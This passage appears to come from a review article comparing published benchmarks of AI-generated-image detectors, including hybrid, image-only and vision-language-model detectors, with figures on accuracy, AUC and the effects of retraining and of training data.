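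Ren and colleagues don't report accuracy on real and generated images separately. They describe their samples as balanced, but UniFD scored 0.2% on one dataset. A detector that labelled everything real would score 50% on a balanced test, so that dataset probably contains mostly generated images. If so, the averages favour detectors that tend to label images as generated.

### Where do hybrids rank?

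The paper groups the methods by architecture but mislabels some of them, listing AIDE as an ordinary ResNet-50 and UniFD as a frequency detector. *DetectZoo* (Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues, 2026), a software toolkit that runs many published detectors through one interface, is a better guide. It classes AIDE as a hybrid and UniFD as a linear classifier on CLIP features.

On that basis, AIDE is the only clear hybrid with published scores in the benchmark. SAFE is hard to classify because the paper seems to confuse it with FatFormer, which adds frequency features to CLIP. The table shows some of the detectors' published scores, averaged over the datasets.

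| Detector | Type | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Community Forensics, original release | Image-only | 81% |
| PatchCraft | Image-only | 73% |
| DRCT with a CLIP encoder | Image-only | 72% |
| AIDE, trained on GenImage | Hybrid | 71% |
| SAFE | Unclear | 71% |
| AIDE, trained on ProGAN | Hybrid | 65% |
| AIDE, trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Hybrid | 59% |
| UniFD | Image-only | 42% |
| CNNSpot | Image-only | 38% |

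Counting only the original release of Community Forensics, the three versions of AIDE rank fourth, tenth and thirteenth out of 19. Hybrids don't rank higher as a group, but AIDE is the only hybrid, so this is weak evidence. Small differences in score also mean little, because AIDE's Stable Diffusion version scores 98.4% on GenImage in this benchmark, while AIDE's developers reported 86.88%.

Ebrahimi and colleagues are more favourable, concluding that CLIP-based and hybrid detectors generalise best. But their evidence comes from older benchmarks such as GenImage, and their list of the strongest methods includes SAFE, which by their own description is neither CLIP-based nor hybrid.

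### REALIS: newer generators, the same real images

REALIS, which appeared in September 2026, is a better-controlled test. Gushchin and colleagues had a language model turn a description of each real image into a prompt, then gave the prompt to three or four generators. They applied the same filters for size, brightness and quality to real and generated images. The hardest part, Expert, covers 16 generators released since late 2024, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2. For each generator, they compare a detector's scores on the generated images with its scores on the same pool of real images, so differences between generators can't come from the real images.

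The team also made a distorted copy of each image. They applied a random chain of changes, such as compression, blur and noise, and often shrank the result or added an invisible watermark. The table gives average AUC on the seven open-source generators in Expert.

| Type of detector | Clean | Distorted |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised detectors retrained on REALIS | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Vision-language models without retraining | 0.73 | 0.59 |
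| Specialised detectors as released | 0.72 | 0.54 |

These averages cover only detectors the team selected for good results on clean images. Across all 18 vision-language models, the median was 0.625 on clean images and 0.538 on distorted ones.

The groups of specialised detectors include both hybrids and image-only detectors, so the next table separates some of them. It gives their AUC on the same part of Expert, before and after retraining.

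| Detector | Clean, as released | Clean, retrained | Distorted, as released | Distorted, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE (hybrid) | 0.501 | 0.578 | 0.517 | 0.586 |
| UniFD (image-only) | 0.440 | 0.823 | 0.422 | 0.752 |
| RINE (image-only) | 0.547 | 0.851 | 0.443 | 0.634 |
| DRCT (image-only) | 0.656 | 0.826 | 0.535 | 0.685 |
| SPAI (image-only) | 0.737 | 0.827 | 0.541 | 0.594 |

After retraining, UniFD had the best AUC of any detector on distorted images, although it is one of the oldest and simplest. AIDE remained close to chance. Its results may partly reflect a technical fault, since the released version had an AUC of 0.081 on GenImage, which suggests that its scores were reversed. Reversing them on Expert would barely change its AUC there, which is near 0.5.

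LASTED, which uses text only during training, did better than AIDE. After retraining, LASTED had an AUC of 0.81 on Expert, though the image-only detector DMID reached 0.92.

At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the retrained detectors caught an average of 72.1% of generated images in the validation set, 69.3% in the ordinary test set and 44.7% in Expert. They wrongly flagged about 16% of real images in each set. Earlier tests showed the same pattern.

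The detectors varied widely around the average. AIDE, LASTED and DMID each flagged fewer than 1% of real images, while Effort flagged more than half. But LASTED also caught only 12% of the generated images in Expert.

Images from commercial generators were only slightly harder to detect than those from open ones, with an average AUC of 0.744 against 0.754. Some commercial generators were fairly easy, such as Google's Imagen 4 Ultra at 0.83, while Recraft V4 was at 0.66 and the open-source Kandinsky 5 at 0.64. Yet Imagen 4 was among the hardest generators for the detectors that Ren and colleagues tested without retraining. The two studies used different versions of Imagen 4 and different measures, but the contrast suggests that some new generators are hard to detect mainly because older training sets contain nothing like them.

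### Detectors that answer in words

Researchers use the term "zero-shot" when they ask a general-purpose vision-language model to label images without training it for detection. A label gives no score to rank images by, but researchers can still compute an AUC by counting ties as half. If R is accuracy on real images and F is accuracy on generated ones, then

AUC = FR + ½[F(1 − R) + (1 − F)R] = (F + R) / 2

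The first term covers pairs in which the model labels both images correctly, and the second covers pairs in which it gives both the same label. For such a model, AUC equals balanced accuracy.

Fine-tuning a model for detection doesn't remove the problem of new generators, as FakeVLM's low score on GPT-Image-2 images showed.

In an early test of zero-shot use, *FakeBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 14 models on 3,000 real images and 3,000 images from ten generators. Some models came close to human accuracy, which was 74.51% in a study of 34 people. The people were less accurate on real images than on generated ones. Asking the models to reason step by step before giving a verdict did not help them detect fakes.

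REALIS also reports lower scores for the "thinking" versions of newer models. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL had an AUC of 0.706 on clean Expert images when it answered directly and 0.613 in its thinking version. For the 30-billion-parameter version, the figures were 0.688 and 0.636. Longer reasoning may give a model more chances to explain away a faint visual clue, but neither study tests this explanation.

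Vision-language models can lean strongly towards answering "real" or "generated". Those in *SynCred-Bench* usually called generated images real. In REALIS, distortion made the vision-language model in the error analysis flag more real images as generated and miss fewer generated ones, even though it had become worse at telling the two apart.

In *Beyond Generation* (October 2026), Salamon, Franqueira and Li reported a small test on faces. They used 50 photographs from Flickr and 50 portraits from each of seven recent generators. First they showed each model one image at a time. Then they showed it a photograph and a generated portrait together and asked which was generated.

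| Model | One image | Pair of images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.8% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 | 69.5% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5 | 64.5% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 62.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.3% | 61.3% |
| Seed 1.6 | 56.8% | 55.7% |

GPT-5.2 was the best model in both tests. Its accuracy with single images ranged from 65.8% on Gemini 3 portraits to 87.9% on Flux.2 Pro portraits. It had no consistent advantage on images from OpenAI's own generators, scoring 84.3% on GPT-Image-1 and 72.1% on GPT-Image-1.5.

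The study doesn't report separate accuracy on real and generated faces, so we can't tell from the 78.8% how often GPT-5.2 would label a real photograph as generated. The paired test avoids part of this problem, because a tendency to label every image real doesn't help a model that must pick one of two images. Accuracy on pairs also means nearly the same thing as AUC. On pairs, Gemini 2.5 did slightly worse than guessing.

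All the images were clean, high-quality portraits, and the photographs came from a well-known public collection that the models may have seen in training. Both probably make the task easier than it would be on a social network.

### Images circulating on social media

Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, tested six detectors on images posted on X. They drew on Community Notes, which lets users add context to misleading posts. From posts made between 2023 and 2025, they took 10,866 images classed as AI-generated and the same number of real images that had appeared with a false description. Three of the detectors, SPAI, RINE and B-Free, are image-only, and the other three are vision-language models.

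| Detector | Real accuracy | Fake accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAI | 75.3% | 41.5% | 58.3% |
| RINE | 69.5% | 52.8% | 61.0% |
| B-Free | 72.2% | 52.7% | 62.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.0% | 70.2% | 69.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 78.8% | 52.3% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.9% | 55.0% | 69.9% |

All three vision-language models had higher overall accuracy than the specialised detectors. GPT-5-mini caught slightly more of the generated images than B-Free and wrongly flagged fewer of the real ones, 15.1% against 27.8%. The claim about real images needs to be tested at similar recall, and in this comparison, which does so, the system that uses language did better.

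Several features of the data make that lead less certain. The researchers labelled the images automatically, using keywords and Gemma 3, which was also one of the models they tested. In a manual check, 91% of the labels for AI-generated images and 92% of those for miscaptioned images were correct, so even a perfect detector would score only a little over 90%. Some of the images may also have been in the vision-language models' training data. And the dataset leaves out any generated image that nobody on X recognised as misleading.

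The results over time are easier to trust, because these problems should affect early and late images similarly. Between early 2023 and late 2025, the share of generated images that RINE caught fell from 74.7% to 39.3%. B-Free's share fell from 70.7% to 41.7%, Gemma 3's from 82.2% to 62.2% and Grok's from 61.1% to 45.7%. False alarms stayed within a narrow range, although the real images also changed from year to year. Both kinds of detector lost accuracy mainly by missing newer generated images.

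*Where Detectors Fail* (Cao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on WildRF, a collection of real and generated images from Facebook, Reddit and Twitter. B-Free had a balanced accuracy of 93.3%, about 31 points higher than on the Community Notes images, so a good score on one set of social media images is evidently a poor guide to the score on another. AIDE did poorly on WildRF, at 60.5% overall and 50.1% on the Twitter images.

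### Training data or architecture?

Ren and colleagues conclude that a detector's training images matter more than its architecture. Their main example is AIDE, which has three versions with the same design but different training images. The paper's text reports average accuracies of 66% after training on GenImage, 63% after ProGAN and 57% after Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the scores on individual datasets average 71%, 65% and 59%. The gap between the best and worst versions is therefore 9 or 12 points, depending on which averages are used. The versions differed much more on MNW, a dataset with images from 46 generators, where the GenImage version scored 53.5% and the ProGAN version 4.7%.

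But their results for DRCT show the opposite. Switching its training images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 2.0 changed its average accuracy by about 1 point, while replacing its CLIP encoder with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, lowered it by about 21 points. The training images may have made little difference because both sets came from versions of the same generator. The effect of the encoder is also uncertain, because Cao and colleagues found that a ConvNeXt version of DRCT did better on average than the others.

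Cao and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing detectors that were all trained on the same part of GenImage, in which the generated images come from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over seven benchmarks.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| DRCT (image-only) | 70.9% |
| Effort (image-only) | 68.4% |
| UniFD (image-only) | 66.8% |
| CNNSpot (image-only) | 63.4% |
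| NPR (image-only) | 61.9% |
| AIDE (hybrid) | 61.0% |

When all the detectors were trained on the same images, the hybrid, AIDE, came last. Its true average may be slightly lower than reported, because its scores on one benchmark average 57.7%, not 67.7% as the paper states. On GenImage, AIDE scored 61.2%, far below the figure its developers reported. Cao and colleagues had lightly compressed GenImage's generated images to match the format of the real ones. AIDE may previously have benefited from the difference in format, or the compression may have damaged the noise patterns it relies on.

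The team then changed only the training images. They adjusted Stable Diffusion 1.4 to produce images that fooled a ResNet-50 detector, using a second loss term to keep those images looking similar to the generator's normal output. Retraining the same detector with these images raised its average balanced accuracy from 63.5% to 78.1%. This gain exceeds the 10-point spread between the six designs in the table, and it required neither text nor a new generator.

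The variety of the added images seems to have mattered more than their number. On five of the benchmarks, adding ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.4 images raised the ResNet-50's accuracy by 4.6 points, while adding the harder ones raised it by 13.1.

In REALIS, retraining raised UniFD's AUC on clean Expert images by 0.38 and RINE's by 0.30. Although the retrained detectors had all learned from the same images, their AUCs ranged from below 0.6 for AIDE to above 0.9 for DMID. Much of this gap must come from architecture, or from how well each design responds to retraining.

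A detector can achieve good coverage without training on examples from every generator. In the ordinary REALIS test set, the retrained detectors had an average AUC of 0.865 on generators they had trained on and 0.853 on those they had not. In the validation set, they did slightly better on the unfamiliar ones. Training on 19 varied generators helped the detectors with others of similar difficulty, but it helped much less with the newest generators in Expert.
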